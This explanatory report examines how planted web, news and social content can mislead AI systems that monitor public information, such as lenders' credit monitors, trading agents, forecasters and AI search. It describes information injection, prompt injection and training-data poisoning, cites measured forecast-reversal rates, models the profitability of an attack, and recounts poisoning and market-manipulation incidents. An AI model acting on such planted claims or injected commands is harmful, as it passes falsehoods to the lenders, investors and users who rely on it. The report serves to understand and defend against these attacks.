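# Planted web and news content aimed at AI systems that monitor public information

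## What AI monitors read and where planted content enters

An AI monitor is a system that reads public information, continuously or on request, and produces an alert, summary, forecast or answer, or takes an action. Banks, brokers, intelligence agencies, security teams and search engine users rely on such systems in 2026. Much of what the systems read comes from news sites, blogs and social media, where almost anyone can publish. Planted content is material published to change what a monitor, or the people who rely on it, will conclude.

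In a hypothetical case, a lender to Halden Freight, a mid-sized haulage company, runs a monitor that collects new articles about Halden every morning, picks out the few that bear on its finances, and estimates the chance that it will default (miss a debt payment) within a year. The estimate is usually near 3%, and a credit officer gets an alert if it passes 10%. One night, someone publishes an article on a site that resembles a trade newspaper, falsely claiming that Halden's largest customer has cancelled its contract and that Halden has hired insolvency lawyers. By morning, the estimate is 14%, and the officer has an alert with a summary and a link.

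Real products do similar work. In *Credit risk*, Moody's lists default probabilities, early-warning flags and "news-based credit sentiment" among its measures for companies. In *NewsEdge Credit*, Moody's Analytics describes a web application that scores credit-relevant news and alerts users to the events behind a score. *Modeling and Detecting Company Risks from News* (Pei, Vadlamannati and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that extracts seven kinds of company risk, including supply-chain trouble and regulation. The team, from Bloomberg and the University of Michigan, ran it on more than 277,000 Bloomberg News articles.

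Most new monitors use a language model to read their sources. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text, its training data, to predict what text comes next. After further tuning, it can summarize an article or answer questions about it. Its training data stop at some date, so the monitor has to supply later news through retrieval, the step in which a system searches a collection or the web and picks the passages the model will read. Those passages, the question and the operator's instructions together make up the context, the text the model processes when it produces an output. An agent is a system in which the language model also chooses the next step, such as what to search for, which tool to use, or whether to stop.

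Operators accept the risks of open text because they want a language model's judgment of it. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a forecasting system at the investment firm Bridgewater, gives the example of a news article claiming that a building is slowly tilting. This is obviously bad for the value of the property next door, but it is hard to put into a statistical model of house prices. A language model can use the article immediately, whether or not the claim is true.

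### Five stages, and what an outsider can reach

The attacker considered here is an outsider who can only publish content. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) studies an attacker who can neither see nor change the search system, the model or the user's questions. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) assumes an attacker who has a public account on a platform such as X but cannot take over a major news agency.

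A monitor first collects pages, which may come from a crawler (a program that visits websites and copies them), subscription feeds, social media or a search engine. Large news crawls and commercial news services take in tens of thousands of sites without vetting them, according to Lu and Zhang, so at this stage the outsider only has to publish. The outsider also writes the page's headline, stated publisher and date. Lu and Zhang found declared dates from 1995 to 2029 in the 17.4 million articles they took from a public news crawl covering 2024 and 2025, and they used the time of the crawl instead. A lender that buys a closed feed from one news agency avoids most of this exposure, because the outsider would then have to deceive that agency's reporters or break into its systems.

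The selection step reduces thousands of pages to a handful. In Lu and Zhang's test system, a language model writes five search queries, and software finds the 20 articles closest in meaning to the queries and the original question. The model then rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the standard version of the system keeps up to ten articles that score at least 4. The outsider never sees the queries, but a lender's questions about Halden are easy to guess, and an article about Halden's insolvency is relevant to them whether or not it is true. Some systems, such as the agents that Alur and colleagues describe, choose each query based on earlier results, so a planted page could also influence what they search for next.

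The outsider's words reach the model at the reading stage. The outsider controls the claim, the supposed sources, the amount of detail and the tone, and can add text phrased as a command, but cannot change the operator's instructions. An attack at this stage requires no malfunction. Wang and Saxena point out that a trading agent's instructions already direct it to treat news as evidence and act on it, so an agent that acts on plausible fake news is following its instructions. Similarly, a lender's monitor built to react quickly to genuine reports of insolvency will also react to invented ones.

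The next step is to combine several forecasts, because a single reading gives an unsteady answer. Lu and Zhang draw five forecasts from the model and take the median. Bridgewater's system sends out several agents to research the question separately, then a supervisor agent looks for disagreements, runs more searches to settle them and issues one probability. Alur and colleagues also tried having a model weigh the separate forecasts, but it did worse than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. An outsider can't directly control this step, but a planted page has more influence when more of the combined forecasts rely on it. If all five forecasts use the same summaries and those include the planted page, the median offers no protection. Separate searches offer more protection if only one or two agents find the page. A supervisor that looks up a disputed fact might expose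 the planted claim, or might find the same page again.

Bridgewater's system then applies a statistical correction called Platt scaling, which can enlarge or shrink a planted article's effect depending on where the forecast starts. Language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. Platt scaling counters this by multiplying the log-odds of the forecast, log(p/(1−p)), by one fitted constant and adding another. With a multiplier of 1.5 and nothing added, 30% becomes 22% and 70% becomes 78%, so an article that moved the raw forecast from 30% to 70% would move the final one by 56 points instead of 40. Near 0%, the correction shrinks the gap. Halden's 3% and 14% would become about 0.5% and 6%, though a lender would presumably set the alert threshold based on the corrected numbers.

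The last stage is alerting or acting, where the outsider can choose little beyond the timing. The operator decides whether a 14% estimate triggers an email or an automatic freeze on Halden's credit. Robinhood (2026), a US broker whose customers can let AI agents trade for them, requires manual approval of each trade by default but lets customers switch this off. Human review helps only if the reviewer checks the sources behind the summary. In Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which covers 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. About 9% use chatbots for news in those markets, so fewer than half of those users say they check regularly.

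### Monitors in use in 2026

Among AI monitors, trading agents can turn an article into a loss most directly. When Robinhood opened to outside agents in May, it described an investor whose agent watches a sector for new companies and analyst upgrades and rebalances the portfolio accordingly (Robinhood, 2026). By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents. Robinhood then announced agents built into its own app, an upcoming feature that runs a standing instruction around the clock, and optional data sources, including one that tracks "emerging narratives from social chatter" about thousands of stocks. Wang and Saxena say Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed.

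Forecasting systems estimate the probability of events such as elections, defaults or ceasefires. The benchmark ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026, Forecasting Research's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current material, filters it for relevance and recency, and merges the forecasts of several models. One weakness of the comparison is that the organizers last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolate from them. The benchmark also doesn't measure resistance to planted articles, though a good accuracy score gives people a reason to rely on a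 system more.

AI search assistants have by far the most users. Google's *A new era for AI Search*, a post from its May 2026 developer conference, reports that the search engine's AI Mode has passed one billion monthly users. Google also announced "information agents" that monitor blogs, news sites and social posts day and night for changes relevant to a user's question, then send a synthesized update. 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode starts rolling out Search agents* (2026) reports that the rollout began in June with subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) would call these systems agentic because the model plans, picks tools, observes the results and continues. News is a small part of what people ask chatbots about. The Reuters Institute found that 10% of people use them for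 news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source.

Security companies run monitors that turn public reports of hacking into warnings for customers. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such workflow, used in production at a large technology company; most of the paper's team works at Microsoft. A crawler collects articles, a triage step rejects some and ranks the rest, a deeper search gathers supporting material, and the last step drafts a report with technical traces of the attack, such as file hashes and internet addresses. The deeper search follows links in the first article, so whoever wrote that article has chosen some of the pages the monitor reads next. In triage tests, GPT-4o, o3-mini and two specially tuned models caught most of the articles that experts wanted but also let through many that experts would have rejected.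 All four models are well behind the best of late 2026.

Governments apply the same approach to open-source intelligence (intelligence from publicly or commercially available information). The CIA's tool, Osiris, writes annotated summaries and answers follow-up questions through a chatbot. Thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it by May 2024, according to Bajak (2024), *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*. *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, a Cipher Brief opinion piece on how agencies absorb AI, still uses Osiris as the standard example. In public health, the World Health Organization uses a system called EIOS to spot outbreaks in public information. More than 110 member states use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*,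 and the version officially launched in October 2025 has AI built in. Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of AI in open-source intelligence and cyber investigation and found much work on collection and analysis but little on verification. Every evaluation of an agentic system took place under benign conditions, with nobody trying to deceive it.

### Three routes of attack

Someone who wants to mislead the lender's monitor about Halden can plant a false claim, a command, or material for a future model to learn from.

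| Route | What somebody plants | When it takes effect | Access needed | In the Halden case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information injection | A false claim that the system treats as evidence | When the monitor next retrieves the page | A place to publish that the monitor collects from | An invented report of a cancelled contract |
| Prompt injection | Text that the system may obey as an instruction | When the monitor next retrieves the page | The same, if the text sits on a web page; otherwise access to the user's prompt | Text in an article that tries to dictate the risk rating |
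| Training-data poisoning | Content meant for the data behind a later model | After a developer trains and releases that model | Pages that end up in the developer's training data | Many pages, over a long time, that describe Halden as chronically insolvent |

The same article can contain both prompt injection and information injection. Prompt injection plants a command that has to override the operator's instructions, and developers train models to resist that. Information injection plants a false claim and leaves the instructions alone. Wang and Saxena call these attacks on the "control plane" and the "data plane". In their tests on trading agents, fabricated news changed 62% of decisions, while injected commands changed 14%.

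Training-data poisoning is slower and less certain, because the outsider cannot know which pages a developer will keep, but it is also harder to undo. If the trade-newspaper look-alike goes offline, later searches that check the live web will no longer find the false article, but a model that learned the claim in training will keep it. John Beieler, the AI lead at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, told Bajak in 2024 that nobody could delete a single piece of information from a language model and robustly guarantee that it was gone.

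Researchers do not agree on what to call these attacks. Lu and Zhang call theirs "news-corpus poisoning", although it changes no model and amounts to information injection through a crawled news archive. Wang and Saxena reserve "retrieval poisoning" for attackers who can write to a curated collection. The practical difference is who can add documents, and anyone can add them to an archive that copies any site it finds.

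### Error, slant and promotion

If a reporter mistook Halden Freight for Halden Foods, which has gone out of business, the estimate would jump just as it would after a planted story. Before Lu and Zhang planted anything, their forecaster was already badly wrong on some questions where genuine coverage pointed toward an outcome that never happened, for instance after reports of an apology letter from Zelensky to Trump. They suspect that the model treats any article on the topic as strong evidence. If so, planted content partly exploits the model's poor weighing of evidence, which operators would have to fix even if nobody planted false stories.

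True statements can also mislead. An investor who profits if Halden's shares fall might publish an accurate account of a late payment in March and the finance chief's departure, but leave out the new credit line that Halden secured in April. A fact-checker would find no false claim, so the article isn't information injection in the strict sense, but it is still planted content if the investor wrote it to raise the monitor's estimate. Wang and Saxena list selective evidence as a separate technique from inventing facts.

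Halden's press office also tries to influence the estimate, usually legitimately. Companies now practise generative engine optimization (GEO), writing and structuring pages so that AI assistants find and cite them. A page that sets out Halden's real repayment schedule in plain sentences makes the monitor more accurate. But it is deceptive to use the same techniques to spread praise of the company's finances from a made-up "independent analyst".

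These cases differ in whether the content is true and why it was published, and a monitor cannot tell either from the text alone. Wang and Saxena argue that a defender who has only the text cannot distinguish an invented report of a chief executive's arrest from a genuine breaking story in the same form. The defender also needs either provenance, meaning verifiable evidence of who published an item and whether anyone has altered it, or information about the state of the market at that moment. Halden's lender has an easier way to check, because it can telephone the customer that supposedly cancelled.

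## Who gains from misleading a monitor

The false article about Halden Freight could have come from a trader, a rival, a fraudster, or someone with no interest in haulage. They would want different things from the lender's monitor, and some would settle for making it useless.

| Who | What they want changed | How they gain |
|---|---|---|
| Traders and short sellers | A forecast or a trading decision, often only for minutes or days | They take a position before the article appears and close it once the price moves (short sellers sell borrowed shares and profit if the price falls) |
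| Prediction-market bettors | A forecast that other traders follow, or the source that decides who won | The bet pays out, or its price rises enough to sell |
| States | What chatbots and analysts report about a war, an election or a government | Support at home or abroad, or confusion among opponents |
| Firms selling influence | Which brands and claims an assistant repeats | Fees from clients |
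| Scammers | The website, phone number or product an assistant recommends | Money or passwords from people who follow the recommendation |
| Activists who object to AI | The reliability of AI answers in general | Publicity, and less reliance on AI |
| The people and companies under watch | Their own rating | Cheaper credit, more customers or less scrutiny |

A short seller might need the 14% estimate to last only one morning, while Halden's managers would want it to stay at 3% through a bad quarter. Others just want to prove a point. Readers of *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) discussed a journalist who got ChatGPT and Google's AI tools to tell users that the journalist was very good at eating hot dogs.

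Commercial promotion is already a nuisance for online forum moderators. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported a complaint from the moderators of Reddit's biohacking forum that companies selling peptides and hormone therapy were covertly spamming it so that chatbots would pick up their posts. The forum banned discussion of peptides. 404 Media's follow-up, *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, covered research in which a snippet of text in a single comment could lead AI agents to output spam or scam content. Someone who has learned to do this for a supplement brand could also do it for a short seller.

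### The r/poisonai forum

Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit forum created in January 2026, post absurd falsehoods, hoping AI systems will repeat them. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* cites a post saying that US regulators classify vanilla soy lattes as three-bean soup. The forum had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which calls it r/poison. The motive is ideological. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider movement that wants future models to learn from so much bad material that they become less useful.

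The forum's best-known success came in June, when the search engine DuckDuckGo told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, and that press coverage linked the episode to r/poisonai. The forum's version was an obvious joke in which Vice President JD Vance had infected Trump before dying at age 205. Tom's Guide quotes a WKNA49 passage that tells the same story in the style of a news report, including the phrase "sources familiar with the situation". DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" its Search Assist feature, and fixed the answer.

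The rabies story looks like information injection, although AdNews writes that DuckDuckGo's language model "absorbed" it, which sounds like training-data poisoning. DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that Search Assist scans the web for relevant content, writes a short answer from it and links to one or two sources, so the false article only had to turn up in a search. None of these accounts shows that the forum has made a trained model worse, which is what the movement wants, or that anyone acted on the story. The forum's members risk very little. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the forum because the content is "clearly satire".

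### When an attack pays

For someone who wants money, an attack is worth trying if

p × V > C + q × F

where p is the amount by which the planted content raises the chance that the decision changes, V is what the change is worth to the attacker, C is the cost of writing and publishing, q is the chance of a penalty and F is its size.

Suppose a bettor holds 20,000 "yes" shares in a prediction market on whether a minister will resign this month. The shares trade at 40 cents and pay $1 if the minister resigns. A fund trades in the same market automatically, using a forecasting system designed like Bridgewater's. If the system's forecast changes from "no" to "yes", the fund buys, the price rises to 50 cents, and the bettor sells for a gain of $2,000.

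We can estimate p from an experiment. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) rebuilt Bridgewater's system from its published description, added one fabricated article to the news archive and let the system search as usual. On political questions, 63% of the forecasts that had opposed the article switched to agree with it. Some of these would probably have switched anyway, since in a simpler system about 5% of opposing forecasts on prediction-market questions reversed even when the search had missed the article. Subtracting that 5% leaves roughly 58 percentage points attributable to the article. The bettor doesn't know what the fund's system predicts, so suppose there is an even chance that it predicts "no". Then p is half of 58%, or about 29%.

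Suppose also that publishing costs $150 and that the bettor has a 1% chance of a $20,000 penalty, an expected cost of $200. The expected gain is 0.29 × $2,000 = $580, so the attack makes $230 on average after both costs. It would break even if p were 17.5%. If the chance of a penalty were 3%, the bettor would lose $170 on average. All the inputs except the reversal rates are invented, and small changes in them determine whether the attack is profitable.

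The 63% already accounts for searches that missed the article, so multiplying it by a retrieval rate would count those misses twice. Zhang and Stadie's results for a simpler system, which searches once and makes one forecast, illustrate this. On political questions, the system found the article in 33% of runs. When they placed the article directly in the model's context, 88% of opposing forecasts reversed. Multiplying the two gives 29%, and the 5% background rate in the other runs adds about 3 points. The total of 32% is close to the 31% they measured when the system did its own search. Multiplying that 31% by 33% again would give 10%, about a third of the measured rate.

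### Monitors that attract attack

Monitors that act without review are more attractive targets because more of their changed forecasts lead to changed decisions. If a human reviewer at the fund stopped two of every three trades that the false article caused, the bettor's expected gain would fall from $580 to about $193, which is less than the costs.

Thinly reported subjects are easier to distort. A large listed company gets dozens of genuine articles a day, while Halden may get three in a week, so a false one makes up more of its coverage. An extreme case is a data void, a search topic with so little reliable coverage that a few pages can dominate the results. Zhang and Stadie didn't test obscure companies specifically, but they found that a fabrication had less effect when it was read alongside more material. It changed 60% of decisions when it was one of five passages, and 39% for a single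 agent in the rebuilt Bridgewater system, which read about 22 passages.

When monitors share sources and models, an attacker can reach many decisions with one article. If five funds used the same system and the bettor could sell them 100,000 shares at 50 cents, the expected gain would be $2,900, with the same publishing cost. The funds would not need to use the same model. Zhang and Stadie tested four models from different companies on prediction-market questions, and when given the article, the models reversed 73% to 77% of opposing forecasts.

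Knowing exactly what the monitor is trying to predict also helps an attacker. Prediction markets publish the wording and deadline of every question, whereas an attacker has to guess a lender's questions. Short deadlines help the attacker too, because a correction has less time to arrive. In the simpler system, the article also had a larger effect on shorter-term forecasts, reversing 72% of opposing seven-day stock forecasts and 54% of thirty-day ones.

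### Attacks on the source that settles a bet

Bettors can also manipulate the source used to decide who won, rather than mislead forecasters. A market that settles from one named map or sensor works much like a monitor that applies a fixed rule to a single source. Three recent cases involved markets on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction-market sites. None of the reports mentions an AI system reading the source, but a monitor relying on the same source could have picked up the same error.

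The first case concerns Myrnohrad, a Ukrainian town that Russian forces were trying to take in November 2025. Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15* (2025) would pay out if the map published by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, showed any part of a particular intersection shaded red. Later loss of control did not matter, so a brief false edit could be enough. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the map showed a Russian advance, the bet paid out, and the advance then vanished. Militarnyi's *In November, an ISW Analyst Manipulated the Situation in Myrnohrad* puts the total staked at $1.3 million and the possible profit for some players at up to 33,000%.

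ISW (2025) confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and said it had removed the edit before the next day's work began. Its statement does not name a culprit, give a motive or mention betting. It dates the edit to the night of November 15–16, US Eastern time, but 404 Media reports that the false advance was on the map by 10:48 UTC on November 15, at least half a day earlier. Responsible Statecraft attributes the edit to an "apparent intervention" by a staff member, and Militarnyi's headline states this as a fact, but both cite 404 Media for what happened to the map, so they add little corroboration. The false edit is well established, but these sources don't prove the link to bettors, though it is plausible. The rules of a related market, Polymarket's *Will Russia capture all of Myrnohrad by November 30*, exclude temporary errors in the map.

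In March 2026, bettors pressured a reporter to change a story. Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, had reported that an Iranian missile struck open ground near Beit Shemesh on March 10, causing no injuries. Bettors had wagered more than $14 million on Polymarket on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the rules an intercepted missile did not count. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) writes that people who had bet on "no" first asked him politely for a correction. Someone then forged a screenshot in which he seemed to agree that the missile had been intercepted, and it circulated on X. An acquaintance of another journalist offered that journalist a share of the winnings to persuade Fabian to change the story. Finally, a man who spoke of losing $900,000 threatened Fabian and his family. The Washington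 Post (2026) reviewed one of the threatening messages. Fabian refused to change the report and went to the police, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved.

The forged screenshot was itself planted content. A monitor that collected posts from X could have treated it as evidence that the original report was wrong, even though the article never changed.

The third case involved a sensor rather than a journalist. On April 15, 2026, a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded a sudden spike, and a trader who had bet $119 on a high reading made $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike and that the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering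 After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the disputed Paris contracts had drawn about $1.4 million in bets. The French weather service inspected the station and filed a complaint for tampering. Police were still investigating in April, so tampering was strongly suspected but not proven. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport.

At the odds in the Paris bet, a bettor trying to force the result would need to succeed only about once in 181 attempts to recover the stakes. Long-shot bets are therefore tempting even with an unreliable method, as long as the other costs and the expected penalty are small.

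### The loss when false reports fool nobody

False reports do damage even if the lender knows how common they are and reasons perfectly. Suppose it monitors 10,000 companies, of which 1%, or 100, are really about to fail, and that a report of insolvency appears for 90% of those. If false reports appear for f of the healthy companies, the chance that a company with a report is really failing is

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × f)

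With f at 0.1%, there are 90 true reports and about 10 false ones, so the lender can be 90% sure that a reported company is insolvent. With f at 2%, there are 198 false reports alongside the same 90 true ones, and the figure drops to about 31%. The lender then has to check 288 companies instead of 100, and if it freezes credit automatically when it is more than 50% sure, none of the 90 real failures will trigger the freeze. An insolvent haulage company would benefit from false insolvency stories about its competitors, because the lender would take longer to believe the true story about it.

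Language models don't reliably become more cautious when sources conflict. Zhang and Stadie gave models two fabricated articles that argued in opposite directions, to see if the forecasts would become too uncertain to use. The models mentioned the conflict in 83% of their written explanations, but none of the 614 explanations hedged on the direction. The forecasts stayed confident, and the attacker could no longer control which way they went.

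Economists have studied a related problem, signal jamming, in which one party secretly distorts the evidence that another party is learning from. In "A 'Signal-Jamming' Theory of Predation" (1986), Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole consider a new company that uses its early profits to judge whether to stay in a market. The established company secretly cuts prices to make those profits look bad. The newcomer expects this and allows for it, but the established company still has to cut prices, because otherwise the newcomer would take its higher profits as a sign of a better market. Jeremy Stein's "Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms" (1989) applies the same logic to managers who give up good investments to raise current earnings. Investors expect this and correct for it, so they are not misled, but companies still lose the good investments.

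The same argument applies to companies that promote themselves to AI monitors. Suppose Halden can add an amount a of flattering coverage at a cost of ka²/2. Each unit of coverage raises the monitor's estimate of Halden's health by w, and each unit of that estimate is worth v to Halden. Halden's best choice is then a = vw/k. A lender that knows v, w and k subtracts the expected effect of the flattery and ends up with the estimate it would have had without any. Halden gains nothing from the spending, but if it stopped on its own, the lender would still subtract and Halden would look worse than it is.

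This correction works because the lender knows who is doing the flattering and how much they gain from it. With false insolvency reports, the lender knows at most how common they are. It can't tell which of the 288 are false without checking each company, so some of the information is lost, along with the money people spend planting the stories.

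## Getting planted pages found and read by machines

A false article about Halden Freight has no effect until the lender's monitor finds it among billions of other pages. AI assistants mostly find pages using the same technology as ordinary search engines, which people have been trying to trick since the 1990s.

### How a page gets selected

A crawler starts from a list of known pages, follows their links and saves a copy of each page it finds. It may return to a large news site every few minutes and to a new blog only after weeks, so an attacker who wants a page found quickly has a reason to post on a big platform.

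The search engine files these copies in an index. The traditional kind works like the index of a book, listing the pages that contain each word. Many newer systems also cut pages into passages and use a model to convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. The question gets an embedding too, and the software fetches the passages nearest to it. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists,

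similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

where q is the question's embedding and d is the passage's. "Halden has hired insolvency lawyers" should score well against "Is Halden about to go bust?", although the company's name is the only word they share.

The search engine then ranks the matches by signs of quality such as the site's reputation, the links to the page and its date. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads each of the top candidates alongside the question and scores it again. Reranking removes pages that only mention Halden in passing. It may well help a planted article, because somebody wrote it to answer exactly this question.

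### How AI search differs from a list of links

An attacker no longer has to get a page to the top of the search results. Few people click on the eighth result, but an assistant that reads ten results will read it. Many systems also retrieve passages instead of whole pages, so a paragraph in a forum comment can compete directly with one in a newspaper.

Assistants often split a question into narrower ones and search for each separately, which Google calls "query fan-out". An attacker who can't outrank established sites in searches for "Halden Freight" might still have the only page about a cancelled Halden contract. If a user asks whether Halden is a safe borrower and the assistant searches for cancelled contracts on its own, it will find the attacker's page.

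The assistant then merges what it has read into one answer, which makes it harder to see who made each claim. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain explains that people who read on his own website that he is the world's greatest hot-dog-eating journalist will suspect bias, but the same sentence in an AI answer seems to come from Google or OpenAI. Links help only if people follow them, and Germain found that the linked page sometimes doesn't contain the information.

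Other people are also less likely to notice a chatbot's false answer. Lawfare points out that a chatbot repeats a claim in a private conversation, with no post to flag and no engagement data to study.

### SEO poisoning before AI assistants

Search engine optimization (SEO) means making a page rank higher in search results, often by honest means such as writing clear titles. SEO poisoning means manipulating rankings so that deceptive or malicious pages appear near the top.

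Link schemes exploit the idea on which Google was founded. PageRank, the formula that Sergey Brin and Larry Page published in 1998, treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes themselves. In its usual form, the score of a page p is

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

where N is the number of pages on the web, the sum covers every page q that links to p, L(q) is the number of links on q, and d is usually 0.85. Even a page that nobody links to gets 0.15/N. If its only link goes to p, it passes on 85% of that, or 0.1275/N. Someone who creates 1,000 such pages therefore adds 127.5/N to p's score, when the average page has a score of about 1/N. Search engines have since added many other signals and learned to discount suspicious links, but this can take time. In 2011, The New York Times reported that the US retailer J.C. Penney had ranked first for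 searches such as "dresses" and "bedding" for months, with the help of thousands of links that somebody had placed on unrelated websites. Google demoted the retailer after the newspaper asked about it.

An attacker can also exploit a site's good reputation by posting on it. ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025) describes scammers who put PDFs containing fake customer service numbers on government and university websites, including those of several US universities and Pennsylvania's gambling regulator. The scammers wrote the documents as questions that customers might ask, and repeated the same material on open forums such as Goodreads. Google's AI answer then presented a fake number as genuine. A system that counts sources would treat this as agreement among a university, a state agency and a group of readers, although the same people had supplied all the material.

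Look-alike sites imitate a particular organization instead, as the false trade newspaper did in the Halden case. Fake shops are a common version, and TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found them in ChatGPT's answers. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes scammers who targeted people searching for help with payment apps such as Venmo and Cash App. Some of these people were trying to report a fraud, so the scammers running the fake support line could defraud them again.

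Cloaking means showing a search engine's crawler one page and human visitors another. In 2006, Google temporarily removed BMW's German website from its results because the site showed text full of search terms to the crawler but not to visitors. The technique works because a crawler normally identifies itself by name when it requests a page.

### What GEO adds

SEO gets a page into the search results, and generative engine optimization (GEO) also tries to increase how much of the model's answer comes from it. *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2024), which gave the practice its name, tested this on 10,000 questions. A language model answered each question from five Google results. The team rewrote pages in nine ways and measured a page's visibility mainly by how many of the answer's words were credited to it, with extra weight for words near the beginning.

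Adding citations, quotations or statistics raised visibility by roughly 30% to 40%. Filling the page with search keywords, an old SEO technique, did not help. Pages low in the results gained the most. Adding citations more than doubled the visibility of pages in fifth place, while pages in first place lost about 30%. The main tests used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They covered only pages that were already among the five results, so they provide little evidence about how to get a page into those results.

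*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) measured which page's answer a model adopts when pages give conflicting answers to a yes-or-no question. The page's relevance to the question mattered most. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to find persuasive, made little difference. This doesn't necessarily contradict the GEO study, because a model can quote a page at length without adopting its conclusion. But it suggests that an attacker's article may not need to look scholarly if it answers the question directly.

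Companies can exploit this more simply by publishing a list of the best products in their field and putting themselves first. In an unnamed study that Germain described to Scientific American, ChatGPT cited such a list in about 44% of cases when asked for the best product of some kind. The list may be accurate, but the company that wrote it is not an independent judge.

Providers in China openly advertise GEO services. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports that three-month subscriptions cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) on shopping sites such as Taobao. One provider claimed more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place among the top three recommendations on any AI platform, though providers profit if clients believe such claims.

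Some vendors try to influence what AI systems tell investors. According to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026), listed companies and their PR firms meet GEO vendors before earnings announcements. The vendor lists the questions investors are likely to ask, records how AI systems currently answer them, then writes articles with the preferred story and places them on sites those systems draw from. The aim may be to bury bad news or spread damaging claims about a competitor. A GEO executive told Caixin that vendors guarantee 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI about the results will see the client's version. The service costs about 50,000 yuan ($7,000) a quarter, which is very little for a listed company. A lender's monitoring system that runs the same queries would retrieve the same articles.

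As in the signal-jamming example, companies that do this may gain little but can't safely stop. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in which the answers also get worse for everyone. The founder of one Chinese GEO firm similarly told the state broadcaster CCTV that customers all do it themselves while hoping their competitors won't.

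### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" for thinly covered topics in 2018, and developed the idea with the researcher danah boyd. One of their examples is Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town where a gunman killed more than 20 people in 2017. Before the shooting, few people had reason to search for the town, so there was little to find. In the first few hours afterward, anyone who published quickly could reach many searchers.

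Suppose an assistant reads the ten most relevant passages. If 1,000 genuine pages discuss a topic, a planted page has to outrank all but nine of them. If only three do, as might be the case for Halden, the assistant will read the planted page as long as the search engine has indexed it and scores it as even slightly relevant. Monitors are especially exposed because they look for new developments, which have no genuine coverage at first.

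Attackers can also create a void by inventing a name for a product or disease that doesn't exist. Nobody else has written about it, so every page about it comes from the attacker. The attacker then needs a way to get the name into answers to ordinary questions, such as which fitness tracker to buy.

A void can fill up quickly once people start writing about the subject. The new articles sometimes correct the false claim, but they can also strengthen it by repeating it.

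### Tests with harmless false claims

Several people have planted a harmless falsehood to see whether AI search would repeat it. Germain's test, the hot-dog story that Schneier's readers discussed, needed only one article on a personal website with little traffic. The article described an invented contest in South Dakota and ranked Germain first among technology journalists. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT repeated the ranking to people who asked about it. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that the article had no competition, because Google's data showed essentially no searches for the topic.

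Germain also invented several traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. One supposedly directed traffic in Miami with three hoops spinning. When the Scientific American interviewer searched for the officers during the conversation, Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, still described them as real.

An attempt to repeat the hot-dog test failed. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider claimed in an article that she had won a later contest in Paris, but the AI system still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was because several other pages now mentioned the first contest, including the BBC article that explained it was fake.

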